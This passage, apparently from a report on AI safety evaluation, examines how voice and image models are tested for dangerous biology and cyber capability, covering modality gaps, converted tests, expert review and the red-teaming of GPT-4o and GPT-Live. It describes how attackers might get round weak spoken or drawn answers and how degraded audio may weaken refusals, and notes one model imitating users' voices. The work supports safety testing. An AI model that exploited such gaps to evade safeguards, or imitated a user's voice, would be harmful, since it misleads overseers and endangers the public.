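*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice models on customer service tasks. A simulated customer calls about a return, a flight or a bill, and the model has to carry out the request with software tools. The researchers then check whether the company's database ends up in the right state. They ran each of the 278 tasks twice, once over a clear line with American accents and once with varied accents, background noise and interruptions.

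The comparison nearest to what a developer needs is by Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*. They gave the same questions in text and in speech to the same model, for four models whose weights are public. The answers were in text both times, so only the input changed. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-Omni beside the others:

| Test | Text | Speech | Same model in both? |
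|---|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Audio (2024) | 92% | 66% | Two versions of GPT-4o |
| VERA, average of five subjects | 54.0% (GPT-5) | 11.3% (GPT-realtime) | No |
| τ-Voice, clear line | 85% (GPT-5), 54% (GPT-4.1) | 31–51% (three voice models) | No |
| Big-Bench Hard puzzles | 72.7% | 59.9% | Yes |
| SpeechMMLU exam questions | 73.5% | 70.2% | Yes |

The size of the gap depends heavily on which text model is used for comparison. On τ-Voice, the best voice model was 34 points behind GPT-5 but only three behind GPT-4.1. On VERA, GPT-4o averaged only 16.5% in text, even with web search, about five points above GPT-realtime in speech. Most of the 43-point gap in the table is therefore between GPT-5 and an older generation of models. Lin and colleagues chose the strong baseline on purpose, because a voice model is built to answer quickly even when it reads text, and they say that their design can't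 isolate the effect of modality. Their comparison is a good measure of what people gave up in 2025 by talking to an assistant instead of typing to the best one. It is the wrong comparison for deciding whether a voice model inherits its parent's verdict, unless the parent is GPT-5.

An average can also hide large differences in the gap between text and speech from one task to another. On the puzzles that Hsu and colleagues used, Qwen2.5-Omni followed directions equally well in text and speech, but when it had to work out who was lying in a chain of statements, it scored 89.6% in text and 52.0% in speech. A gap measured on general questions is therefore a poor guide to the gap on, say, laboratory troubleshooting, and a developer has to measure the gap on the questions behind the risk verdict.

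A model can also correctly answer a question in speech that it gets wrong in text. In a set of 1,000 puzzles, Qwen2.5-Omni answered 233 correctly only in text and 107 correctly only in speech. Some of those 107 will be luck, since a model's answers can vary between runs of the same written test. The rest would matter to a developer whose text model had fallen just short of a threshold. The model did far better with audio than without it on questions where tone of voice or background sound affects the answer, but a test that began as text has no such questions.

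Voice models have improved quickly since these studies. On Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* in November 2026, StepAudio 3 Realtime scored 99.7% on Big Bench Audio, and more than a dozen other voice models beat the 92% that GPT-4o scored in text two years earlier. On τ-Voice, the best model in Ray and colleagues' study completed 51% of tasks over a clear line and 38% under realistic conditions. Phonic 1 now scores 79.9% on the leaderboard's τ-Voice test and GPT-Live-1 scores 74.5%, though Artificial Analysis may run the test slightly differently.

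These scores don't show that the modality gap has closed. The leaderboard has no text scores, and today's text models would presumably also answer nearly all the Big Bench Audio questions correctly. When both scores are close to 100%, the test can't show whether the models differ on harder problems. Scores on τ-Voice are lower, so a gap could be visible there, but a developer would still need the text parent's score on the same tasks.

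GPT-Live-1's results are even harder to interpret because it can pass difficult questions to another model. It scored 74.5% when paired with Astra at medium effort and 59.3% when paired with Sol at low effort. Both scores measure a combination of models, but the Safety Advisory Group's finding on GPT-Live was about the voice model without delegation, and no public score tests that finding.

### Adding a third arm

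Comparing text with speech measures only the total loss. To find how much of that loss comes from the conversion and how much from the model, the developer needs a third version of the test, in which a speech recogniser transcribes the synthetic speech and the model receives the transcript as text.

Suppose that Larch, the invented model with the new camera and voice, takes a biology test in all three forms:

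| Arm | What Larch receives | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | The written question | 62% |
| Recovered text | A transcript of the synthetic speech | 58% |
| Speech | The synthetic speech itself | 49% |

The total loss is 13 points, and it splits like this:

text − speech = (text − recovered text) + (recovered text − speech)

62 − 49 = (62 − 58) + (58 − 49) = 4 + 9

The first four points are conversion loss. Larch received text in both of those arms, so the drop must come from converting the question to speech and back. The other nine points are Larch's modality gap, because the words were recoverable from the audio and Larch did worse when it received them as audio. With only the first and last arms, the developer would have attributed all 13 points to Larch.

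The subtraction makes sense only if all three arms use the same model, instructions, reasoning effort and form of answer. If the answers are spoken, the developer also has to check the transcripts it grades, or transcription errors will count against the model.

Many speech models consist of a text model with audio components attached. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) showed that comparing such a speech model with a different text model can exaggerate the difference between listening and reading. Billa measured agreement between the answers of speech models and those of a chain in which speech recognition feeds a text model, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. For the speech model Ultravox, agreement on common-sense questions was 0.65 when the chain used a different text model and 0.78 when it used the one inside Ultravox.

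Billa also found that when Ultravox and its matched chain both misclassified a news story, they chose the same wrong category 96% of the time. In most of those cases the recogniser had got every word right, so the errors came from the text model and would have appeared in any modality. This is the best empirical support for inheriting a verdict within a design like Ultravox's, at least for questions where only the words matter. Qwen2-Audio agreed much less with its matched chain, so a developer can't assume the same of every speech model.

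The split into four and nine is cleaner than it will be in real data. The recogniser makes errors, which count as conversion loss even when the synthetic speech is perfect. It can also hide errors, because a good recogniser may use context to output the intended word where the voice mispronounced it. A transcript also changes how a question looks, for instance by dropping the option letters in a multiple-choice test.

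Hsu and colleagues ran all three arms on Qwen2.5-Omni and got a sensible split on one test and a strange one on the other:

| Test | Text | Recovered text | Speech | Conversion loss | Model's own gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Bench Hard puzzles | 72.7% | 67.4% | 59.9% | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| SpeechMMLU exam questions | 73.5% | 59.2% | 70.2% | 14.3 | −11.0 |

The second row is more likely to mean that the transcripts were poor test questions than that the conversion did great damage and Qwen2.5-Omni then understood the damaged speech better than text. The recogniser got only about 3% of words wrong in a sample of transcripts, which seems too few to explain a 14-point loss unless they were nearly always crucial words. Formatting probably accounts for some of the rest of the loss. Hsu and colleagues caution that their comparison mixes transcription errors with changes in how the question reaches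 the model.

A developer that gets a result like this should fix the middle arm before drawing conclusions. It can restore the layout of the question, try a second recogniser, or have people listen to the questions on which the arms disagree. Listening is slow, but a set of biology questions may contain only a few hundred, and a specialist would notice a mangled reagent name that an overall error rate would not reveal.

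Simulated conversations need a similar check. Ray and colleagues reviewed failed calls on tasks that text models had completed but most of the voice models had not. The simulated customer made the first serious mistake in 9 of 43 cases. The voice model was at fault more often, and it made slightly more errors of logic than of hearing, so better audio alone would not have closed the gap between text and voice.

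### When a low spoken score supports the verdict

How much a low speech score matters depends on which verdict the developer wants to support. If the text model was well below a risk threshold, a somewhat lower speech score is consistent with that verdict, and its exact value matters little. If the text model was rated High and the developer wants to argue that the voice version isn't, the argument depends entirely on the low score. Conversion loss and weak elicitation both lower the score, so either can make a dangerous model look safe.

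Larch's results show how small corrections can erase a safety margin. Suppose its developer would treat a score of 55% as a sign of dangerous capability. Larch scored 49% in speech, six points below that threshold. Adding back the four points of conversion loss brings it to about 53%. If a better setting added another three points, Larch would score about 56%, above the threshold.

A model's settings can affect its score far more than that. On Big Bench Audio, GPT-Realtime-2 scores 71.8% with minimal reasoning effort and 96.6% with high effort. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live rises from 71.3% to 96.6% under the same change. A developer that tested either model only at its fastest setting would have underestimated it by about 25 points, nearly three times Larch's modality gap.

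This is also a reason to doubt that a permanent limit of speech explains the gap. Lin and colleagues argued in 2025 that real-time speech conflicts with complex reasoning, because a model can revise a draft but can't take back a word it has spoken. They found that extra thinking time did not help, but that result came from a single model, Audio Flamingo 3, which scored under 2% with or without it. Grok Voice 3.0 now starts to answer in under a second and scores 98.5% on Big Bench Audio, though that is an easier test than VERA.

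Refusals can also lower the score, so a spoken capability test needs a voice model that doesn't refuse, comparable to the research-only version of GPT-4o in OpenAI's written biology trial. The synthetic caller should also behave more like a determined user, who will repeat a misheard word, spell it out or break the question into parts. A converted test plays each question only once.

Some of the gap between text and speech performance may close without the model gaining any new knowledge. Hsu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni's internal representations of a spoken question and its written version were similar in the middle layers and diverged only in the last ones, where the answer is determined. This suggests that the model had often processed the spoken question correctly but failed to use the relevant knowledge in its answer. Compressing the audio corrected some of the errors that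 occurred only in speech. Developers can also close the gap through training. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) lists several methods, including training a model to answer spoken questions the way a teacher model answers the written ones. A risk verdict that depends on a model's poor performance in speech could therefore become invalid after the next update.

Even a careful spoken test may not capture all of a product's risk. GPT-4o takes typed questions as well as spoken ones, so an attacker who gets poor answers by voice can type instead. For a product like that, a low score in speech doesn't lower the risk below what the text tests found. A low spoken score can support a "below High" verdict only if users cannot type to the voice model and the model doesn't pass hard questions to a stronger system.

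## Converting text evaluations into images

A developer can transcribe a voice model's spoken answers and grade them as usual. An image generator can answer a written test only by drawing, so the developer has to read the answer off the picture, and a wrong answer may mean only that the model draws letters badly. For models that take images as input, turning a written question into a picture is easy, but the result often tests little more than whether the model can read.

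### The test of ChatGPT Images 2.5

When OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025, it named weapons schematics among the new risks, but it ran no additional evaluations under its Preparedness Framework. By September 2026, OpenAI was testing the two models in ChatGPT Images 2.5, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, on biology and cybersecurity. It did so in three steps:

1. Take a task from an existing capability evaluation for language models.
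2. Instruct the image model to draw a picture that contains a visible reasoning scratchpad and a final answer.
3. Grade only the final answer in the picture, using the evaluation's original criteria.

Neither model crossed the High threshold in either domain.

OpenAI did not name the evaluations, give the scores or the number of tasks, or report how any text model did on the same tasks. It also did not say how many attempts each model had, whether a person or a program read the answers, or whether the product's safeguards were off. In the product, a language model checks each request before the image model receives it, and a monitor inspects the finished picture. If those checks were running during the test, every biology question they blocked could have counted as a wrong answer.

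The missing scores would matter less if a known score marked the High threshold, but none does. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published four months earlier for a fast text model, lists the biology evaluations that the company was then using:

| Evaluation | What the model has to do | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal virology troubleshooting | Work out what went wrong in a virology experiment (350 questions) | Multiple choice |
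| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Explain how to fix a published protocol into which someone has put a serious error (108 questions) | Short written answer |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Answer questions that are obscure to anyone who has not done the work | Multiple choice |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find and fix real errors in protocols written by experts | Written answer |

GPT-5.5 Instant scored below the experts' consensus score of 54% on ProtocolQA, yet OpenAI treated the model as High in biology. An image model could also score below the experts on that test without being clearly below High. The finding on Images 2.5 must therefore be a judgment across several results, and nobody outside OpenAI can check that judgment without seeing the results.

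It is harder to see how the cybersecurity half of the test could be converted into images. For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI used hacking challenges, a benchmark called CVE-Bench and a cyber range, a simulated network to attack. Tests like these normally require a model to run a command, see the result and decide what to try next. A single picture with a scratchpad and a final answer doesn't allow that exchange. OpenAI could have built a system that read commands out of each picture, ran them and sent back the results, but its description of the test fits one-off questions much better.

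If OpenAI did use one-off questions, it tested the image models' knowledge of security but not their ability to carry out an attack. The cyber verdict would then still depend partly on the older argument that an image model has no means of running code.

### Three ways to get a drawn answer wrong

To score a point on a test like this, the model has to know the relevant facts, work out the answer and draw it legibly. If any of these steps fails, the answer is marked wrong, and the grader can't tell which step failed.

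The risk of a drawing error grows quickly with the length of the answer. Suppose a model draws each character wrongly with probability q, and that the errors are independent. The chance that it draws an answer of n characters perfectly is

(1 − q)^n

With an error rate of one character in 200, this gives:

| Answer | Characters | Chance of a perfect drawing |
|---|---|---|
| A multiple-choice letter | 1 | 99.5% |
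| A reagent and its concentration | 20 | 90% |
| A corrected step in a protocol | 200 | 37% |
| A short program | 1,000 | 0.7% |

Real errors probably cluster in small or crowded text, and not every error ruins an answer. A reader will understand a misspelt reagent but can't notice a missing zero in a concentration. Still, the same model could look competent on multiple-choice questions and hopeless on code, even if it knew both equally well.

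Bad lettering somewhat limits what the product can do for an attacker, but users can often get around it by asking for the picture again, asking the model to correct one line, or working out a garbled word from its context. Lettering also improves from one release to the next, and OpenAI advertises more accurate infographics as one of the gains in Images 2.5. A verdict that depends on bad lettering will therefore not stay valid any longer than one that depends on poor speech.

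The scratchpad is meant to help the model reason. A text model often does better when it writes out its working, because each new word can build on the words before it. Whether drawn working helps in the same way may depend on how the model produces a picture. OpenAI described GPT-4o's image generation as autoregressive, meaning the model builds the picture piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones. Working drawn at the top of the picture could then inform an answer drawn at the bottom. OpenAI's earlier image generator, DALL·E, was a diffusion model, which starts from noise and refines the whole picture at once. The working and the answer would then take shape together, so the working might do little to improve the answer.

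OpenAI does not state which design Images 2.5 uses. A developer could find out whether the scratchpad helps by running the test with and without it. The developer could also put the answer above the working, which should lower an autoregressive model's score if the working matters.

Some of the reasoning may also happen before any drawing begins. If a feature like the thinking mode that OpenAI added in Images 2.0 is on, a reasoning model could solve the problem and the image model would only have to draw the solution. The score would then reflect the whole product, while a score with the mode off would reflect the image model alone. Both scores are useful, but OpenAI does not report whether the mode was on when it ran its tests.

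OpenAI's practice with text models suggests that the stronger set-up should count. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 Instant as High in cybersecurity based on the model's performance at the "xhigh" reasoning setting, even though it deploys the model at low effort. By the same standard, developers should test an image model with as much reasoning as they can give it.

### Telling ignorance from bad lettering

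A developer can separate these causes with a few extra runs. Suppose that Larch, the invented model from earlier, gains image generation, and that its developer gives it another biology test with short written answers:

| What Larch does | Result |
|---|---|
| Answers in text | 70% correct |
| Draws its answer | 48% correct |
| Draws an answer that the prompt supplies | 80% copied correctly |

The last row is a copying task. Larch needs no biology for it, so any failure there is a failure of lettering. If Larch spoils one answer in five when it copies, it presumably spoils about one in five of the answers it works out for itself. Its score with perfect lettering would then be about

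48% ÷ 0.80 = 60%

Bad lettering accounts for 12 of the 22 points that Larch lost by drawing. The other 10 have a different cause, perhaps that Larch reasons less well when it has to draw its working. If the developer's threshold for dangerous capability is 55%, the drawn score falls below it only because of the lettering.

This correction is rough. Copying a supplied answer is easier than composing one, because the prompt spells out every word, so the true loss from lettering may be more than 12 points. The supplied answers must also match the real ones in length and vocabulary, because a model that can draw "salt water" may still garble the name of an enzyme.

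A developer cannot always compare an image model's score with the same model's text score. If the developer trained the image model separately and it cannot output text, only the parent model can supply a text score, and the difference between the two scores then reflects both the change of modality and the change of model. The developer can instead make the drawing easier by having the model shade one of four boxes, which requires no lettering. If the model scores much higher this way than when it writes its answers to the same multiple-choice questions in the image, difficulty with lettering was lowering its score.

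Reading the scratchpads would take even less work, because the model has already drawn them. If the working arrives at option B but the final answer looks like an 8, the model reached the answer but drew it badly. A scratchpad can also be dangerous in itself, because working that correctly explains why an experiment failed would help a novice even if the model then drew the wrong letter. OpenAI's rule of grading only the final answer keeps the scores comparable with those of text models, but it gives no credit for such an explanation, so a capability verdict based on it errs towards underestimating the risk.

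Repeated attempts help too, because lettering errors tend to change from one picture to the next while ignorance mostly stays put. If Larch knows an answer but draws it legibly only half the time, the chance of at least one good picture in five attempts is

1 − 0.5^5 ≈ 97%

Counting the best of five attempts would be misleading on multiple-choice questions, though, because a model that guesses at random among four options will be right at least once 76% of the time. The most common answer across the attempts is a fairer measure. The best attempt is the right measure when an attacker could recognise success, as with a program that either runs or doesn't. A novice who gets one picture with 50 microlitres and another with 500 can't tell which is correct.

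The developer also has to test the tool that reads the pictures. Text recognition software may misread a correct answer, which lowers the score. A vision model may use context to correct a garbled word, which raises the score, although a human user might do the same. If two tools read a picture differently, a person should check it.

### What a short answer misses

These controls make the converted test a better measure of what the model knows, but the test still doesn't measure what a picture can add. A picture of the letter C gives the same information as a text answer of "C". People who want instructions from an image generator are more likely to ask for a labelled diagram of the apparatus, a floor plan or a sequence of panels, which are useful because they show where things are and how they connect.

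A model could draw a procedure better or worse than its written answers suggest. It might explain the procedure correctly but draw the tubing attached to the wrong port. It might also fail written questions about the procedure but draw the standard apparatus accurately because it learned from many pictures of it. Graders cannot identify either case with the original criteria, which were written for text.

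The two open-ended biology tests would leave the most room for a drawing. When ProtocolQA presents a protocol with an error, a model could answer with an annotated diagram of the corrected set-up. But if the grader checks only for a sentence that names the right fix, even an excellent diagram without that sentence scores zero. A developer could write new criteria for grading the diagram, but that would be more like designing a new test than converting an old one. The bioweapons expert who examined pictures from Images 2.0 judged the pictures themselves, which a converted test would not do.

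For an inherited verdict, a converted image test mainly measures whether the model has the dangerous knowledge and can express it in a picture. It provides very little evidence about whether the picture makes that knowledge easier to use, which was the third of the four premises.

OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) announced a successor to Images 2.5 on 4 November, less than two months after the Images 2.5 card. The new model is faster and can make GIFs, which are short looping animations. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for it. The method that OpenAI described in September produces one still picture per task. An animation can show a movement, such as how to hold or turn a piece of equipment, and a developer that graded only a final answer in the last frame would not assess that movement.

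### Questions shown as pictures

Converting the input is much simpler. The developer can take a screenshot of each written question and send it to the model. This is a useful way to check whether the model reads text in pictures reliably and still refuses harmful requests sent as images. It is a weak test for new capability because the picture adds no information to the text.

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *SEAM*, a benchmark for models that take in both text and images, object to screenshots for a related reason. A screenshot mostly tests whether a model recognises symbols, they argue, and not whether it can reason equally well from a picture and from text. They chose four fields in which people already use two complete notations, one written and one drawn:

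| Field | Written form | Drawn form |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | A line of letters and numbers giving the position (FEN) | A picture of the board |
| Chemistry | A string of symbols for a molecule (SMILES) | A structural diagram |
| Music | Notes as letters (ABC notation) | Sheet music |
| Graph theory | A table of which points are connected | Points joined by lines |

Software converts each written form into a picture of 400 by 400 pixels, and a model can solve every problem from either form alone. The benchmark has 16 tasks with 200 questions each, 3,200 in all, and every question has four options. Tang and colleagues gave the questions to 21 models as text, as images and as both together. These are some of their results:

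| Model | Text | Image | Both together | Same answer to text and image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.4% | 63.2% | 85.7% | 62.7% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 82.7% | 57.8% | 81.4% | 57.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.5% | 56.0% | 51.4% | 53.7% |
| GPT-4o | 63.5% | 48.2% | 62.7% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.3% | 35.0% | 35.9% | 34.7% |

Eighteen of the 21 models did better with text than with images. The three exceptions were small models that scored not far above the 25% they would get by guessing. On average, capable models did worse when shown a picture instead of the equivalent text, which gives some support for inheriting a "below High" verdict from text tests.

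The gap between text and image scores did not shrink as models improved, at least up to 2025. It was about 10 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 25 for the much stronger Claude 4.1 Opus, because the newer model had improved far more on text than on images. Later models may have closed the gap, but a developer should test its own model before assuming so.

The averages also hide questions that a model can answer only from the picture. GPT-5's row limits how many there could have been. GPT-5 answered 63.2% of the image questions correctly and gave the same answer in both forms 62.7% of the time. If all of those shared answers were right, it got only 0.5% of the questions right in the image and wrong in text. If instead it made the same mistake in both forms on every question it got wrong twice, the three percentages in its row imply that it was right in both forms on about 53% of the questions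 and right only in the image on about 10%. On 3,200 questions, that is between 16 and about 320.

Some of those will be luck, as with the puzzles that Qwen2.5-Omni solved only in speech, but there is also a systematic reason to expect them. Models process text in chunks called tokens, and Tang and colleagues found that these can split a notation such as SMILES in awkward places, so that the model misreads the string. A structural diagram avoids that problem. A chemistry evaluation that gives molecules only as strings could therefore underestimate a model whose users can upload a drawing. This may be SEAM's most practical lesson for risk evaluations, because running any question about a known molecule in both forms would take little work.

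Testing with text and image together is also worthwhile. GPT-5 scored about five points higher with both than with text alone, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 15 points lower. An attacker can use text, images or both, whichever works best, so the capability verdict should be based on the highest of the three scores.

### Evaluations that already contain images

Paired tests like SEAM work only where the written form and the picture contain the same information. No notation exists for how a failing cell culture looks, and the questions that worry biosecurity specialists often depend on that appearance.

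The Virology Capabilities Test includes many such questions. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 172 of its 279 questions require an image. The test covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments, in areas where knowledge could serve both legitimate research and misuse, but leaves out openly hazardous material. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes how the biosecurity organisation used the test to examine OpenAI's flagship before release, with access to a version of the model without the usual refusals.

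The questions are hard even for experts, who scored 21.1% on the part that needs no images. OpenAI uses a similar set of 350 SecureBio virology questions, which it has kept out of its models' training. The median expert scored 22.1% on that set, and every model in the GPT-5.5 Instant card scored higher.

The picture in a converted question repeats the text, but the photograph in a virology question adds information that the text lacks, so the virology question has no text version to compare it with. A developer also can't measure a modality gap by comparing scores on the 172 image questions with scores on the other 107, because these are different questions and one group may be harder.

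This also affects what a developer can inherit. OpenAI's biology verdicts on its recent text models already rest partly on questions with images, so they provide some evidence about image input, at least for still pictures of laboratory work. The verdict on Beam, which was tested only on the 107 text questions, would provide no such evidence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* warns that its score does not represent the whole benchmark. Two developers could both report results on the Virology Capabilities Test even though only one had tested its model on images.

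Answers to these questions would be easy to draw because they are multiple choice, but the format can still affect the score. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a life sciences model, lists a virology test in which the model may have to select several options. An image model that drew three letters correctly and the fourth illegibly would probably get no credit for the question.

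A developer can measure how much the photographs contribute by running each question three ways: with no picture, with an expert's written description of the picture, and with the picture itself. The first score shows how well the model does from the wording alone. The difference between the first and second scores shows how much the visual information helps, and the difference between the second and third shows how well the model extracts that information for itself.

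The middle version is easier to run than the image test but is not an adequate substitute for it, because the expert chooses what to describe, which Larch's novice could not do. A model that does well only with the expert's description would be of limited use to the novice. If it does equally well with the photograph, the novice no longer needs the expert.

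## Testing built for the new modality

Native evaluations are tests designed for a modality from the start, with material or tasks that text does not have. The virology questions are an example, because their photographs contain information that no written version of the question has. Native tests can find problems that tests converted from text can't, such as a voice model that starts to imitate the person talking to it. They can also show whether a diagram would be more useful to a novice than a page of text. Their results are harder to interpret than converted scores because there is usually no text result to compare them with.

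### Red-teaming GPT-4o

From early March to late June 2024, more than 100 people from outside the company tried to make GPT-4o misbehave. They spoke 45 languages between them and had backgrounds in 29 countries, with expertise ranging from biology and cybersecurity to law and child safety. OpenAI ran the work in four phases:

| Phase | Red teamers | Version of the model | Inputs | Outputs | Conversations |
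|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early, still in development | Audio, text | Audio, text | Single exchanges |
| 2 | 30 | With early safety measures | Audio, images, text | Audio, text | Single and longer exchanges |
| 3 | 65 | With improved safety measures | Audio, images, text | Audio, images, text | Longer exchanges |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates | Audio, video | Audio | Longer exchanges in real time |

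In the first three phases, the red teamers used an internal tool. In the fourth, they used the voice feature in ChatGPT's iOS app so they could test the model in the same kind of live conversations customers would have.

The red teamers' job was to look for unexpected capabilities, judge new risks and attack the safeguards. OpenAI then turned several of their findings into measurements. To do this, a team has to define what counts as a failure, collect many examples and choose a way to grade them. OpenAI sometimes generated extra synthetic examples and sometimes reran the red teamers' material in a variety of voices. Changing the voice was a sensible check because an attack that worked for one person might have depended on that person's voice.

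The card's main concerns about speech had quite different outcomes:

| Concern | What OpenAI measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model occasionally imitated the user's voice | Whether a classifier noticed a change from the approved voice | It caught every meaningful change in internal tests |
| The model might identify a speaker by voice | Correct refusals, and correct answers to permitted questions | Refusals rose from 83% to 98%, permitted answers from 70% to 83% |
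| The model might guess at traits such as a speaker's intelligence | Whether it refused or hedged appropriately | Accuracy rose from 60% to 84% |
| False claims might be more persuasive when spoken with feeling | Changes in listeners' political opinions | OpenAI rated the risk from voice Low |
| Noise, echoes and interruptions might weaken safety behaviour | No published measurement | Anecdotal evidence only |

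A converted test would have missed the first three problems. If the model answers a harmless question in the user's own voice, the transcript looks innocent. A request to identify a speaker also depends on the recording that comes with it.

The last row matters most for an inherited safeguard verdict, because it suggests that refusals learned in text might hold when the audio is clear but fail when it is degraded. It is also the only row with no published measurement. A developer could measure the effect by playing the model the same harmful requests in clear and degraded audio and comparing how often it refuses.

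The red-teaming provided much less evidence about catastrophic capabilities. Scientists among the red teamers tried the model on their own subjects, and OpenAI reports some of their findings. GPT-4o could identify some protein families from pictures of their structure, but it often made mistakes reading scientific terms or genetic sequences from images. These findings are useful leads, but the card includes no scores for them. Two independent organisations, METR and Apollo Research, also assessed GPT-4o for dangerous autonomous behaviour, but they did so after OpenAI released the version that produced only text.

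### Expert review of Images 2.0

A bioweapons expert reviewed the pictures ChatGPT Images 2.0 drew from OpenAI's prompts and could judge each one as a whole, including whether its parts fitted together correctly. A few were accurate enough to potentially help a novice, so OpenAI applied the safeguards it uses for models rated High in biology.

A positive result from this kind of test doesn't need a large sample. If one picture would help a novice, the model can produce such a picture, however many useless ones it also drew. A negative result would have needed far more support, because the expert might not have seen a helpful one.

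OpenAI does not give the number of prompts or the share of pictures that worried the expert, so "in limited cases" could mean two pictures in 20 or two in 2,000. The difference hardly affects the decision to add safeguards, but it matters for estimating how easily an attacker could get a harmful picture and how much a later model has improved.

The card also doesn't state whether the expert saw pictures from the thinking mode. Web search and reasoning could make a picture more accurate, but the mode also seems less likely to produce forbidden pictures. In its general safety test, OpenAI wrote prompts to provoke such pictures, and 22.0% of the ordinary mode's pictures broke the rules, compared with 6.7% in thinking mode. OpenAI attributes the difference to training that teaches the thinking model to turn a harmful request into a safe one. An expert who reviewed only one mode could easily have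 reached a different conclusion after reviewing the other.

A picture can also be accurate but leave out something a beginner needs, which an expert may fill in without noticing. So although an expert can reliably say that a diagram is wrong, they are less able to judge whether a novice could succeed with it.

### Real and synthetic speech in the GPT-Live tests

By the time OpenAI released GPT-Live, many people had used its earlier voice feature, Advanced Voice Mode. OpenAI could therefore build one test from real conversations and another from synthetic ones.

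For the first, it took audio from users who had agreed to share it, removed personal information and chose difficult examples. For the second, it wrote prompts from its safety policies and converted them to speech. The synthetic set could include situations that rarely come up in real use. These are the results for the larger model, GPT-Live-1, in the six categories that both sets cover (higher is safer):

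| Category | Real audio: old voice model | Real audio: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic: old voice model | Synthetic: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

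OpenAI calls the two sets complementary because synthetic prompts test clear, deliberate risks, including rare ones, while real conversations have more ambiguity, longer histories and persistent users. Failures in the real conversations can be subtler and less severe.

Emotional reliance best shows why both synthetic prompts and real audio are needed. GPT-Live-1's score rose from 0.72 to 0.91 on the synthetic prompts but fell from 0.88 to 0.82 on real audio. A developer with only the synthetic set would have reported a large improvement. Reliance usually builds over a conversation, so a prompt written to test one policy may well miss it. The smaller model, GPT-Live-1 mini, also scored lower on real audio, falling from 0.97 to 0.95 on sexual content. OpenAI describes both declines as slight and not statistically significant, but a lack of significance is weak evidence that nothing got worse.

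The way OpenAI chose the real examples also favours the new models, because it built each category around cases that the old voice models had not handled well. Suppose two models each mishandle 10 kinds of request out of 100, with no overlap. On a test made only from the old model's failures, the old model scores zero and the new one scores 100%, although they are equally safe overall. OpenAI's sets were clearly less extreme, since the old model scored up to 0.96. Still, they are more useful for showing that OpenAI fixed old faults than for finding new ones. The decline in the emotional reliance score is therefore more worrying than its size suggests, because it appeared on a test that probably favoured GPT-Live-1.

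Text models have the same problem. OpenAI used this approach for the production benchmarks in its GPT-5.2 card because scores on its older tests had become too high to show much further progress. As with GPT-Live, it warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

OpenAI does not make it entirely clear how much of the first GPT-Live test took place in speech. It writes that it transcribes the users' audio, generates the model's response and then evaluates that response. The test covers what real users talk about in either case, but it covers accents, hesitation and background noise only if the model received the recording rather than the transcript. OpenAI is clearer about the synthetic test, for which it states that it used the speech as input.

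For catastrophic risks, a developer would probably have to rely mostly on synthetic prompts. Very few customers ask a voice assistant for help with a biological weapon, and those who do are unlikely to have agreed to share their recordings. The developer can make the prompts more realistic by, for example, having specialists write the requests and volunteers say them in their own words, over ordinary phones and in noisy rooms.

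### Red-teaming without the filters

The GPT-Live red teamers tested the models without any of the product's system-level safeguards, such as the monitors that can end a call. In the first of the three rounds, the models also had no safety training, and OpenAI used the results to decide what to work on.

Testing without the filters shows what the model itself will do. If the full product blocks a dangerous answer, a tester may not learn whether the model refused or a monitor caught it, and the developer needs to know this if it later changes the monitor. GPT-4o's final testing phase, in the iOS app, instead checked whether the whole product worked as customers would use it. A verdict on safeguards needs both kinds of test.

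The first round could also have helped with a capability verdict, because a model without safety training is close to the rarely refusing version that capability testers need. OpenAI could have asked biology specialists to compare its spoken help with a text model's written help. A strong result would have been informative, though a poor one might only have meant that the early version was weaker than the finished one.

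The red teamers also found that the new voice models already followed OpenAI's policy on voice cloning and impersonation, whereas GPT-4o had needed a special classifier for unwanted imitation two years earlier. Faults native to a modality can therefore disappear from one generation to the next, and new ones can presumably appear, so a list of the last model's problems is only a starting point for testing the next one.

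GPT-Live has changed since July. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI向开发者开放GPT-Live-1.1语音模型* (2026), GPT-Live-1.1 began to power voice for ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers on 15 October. OpenAI lists a separate system card for it, and the July scores are for the earlier models. 凤凰网 also reports that the new version recognises letters and numbers more reliably and follows instructions better. Both changes could matter for a capability verdict, because technical help often depends on an exact name or quantity.

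In November, OpenAI also made GPT-Live-1.1 available to developers, who can choose which model handles the complex work it delegates, so the safeguards on that work may differ between applications. A native test run inside ChatGPT would not cover every combination of models and safeguards. OpenAI or the developer would have to test the ones that differ in ways that matter.

Tests with image input can reveal similar changes. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.1 reports a test in which the forbidden request combines text with a picture. The thinking version handled self-harm requests of this kind worse than its predecessor did, though it scored as well on StrongReject, a standard test of resistance to jailbreaks. The two tests cover different topics, so the picture may not have caused the decline. But a developer that looked only at the jailbreak score would have missed it.

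### The GPT-4o persuasion study

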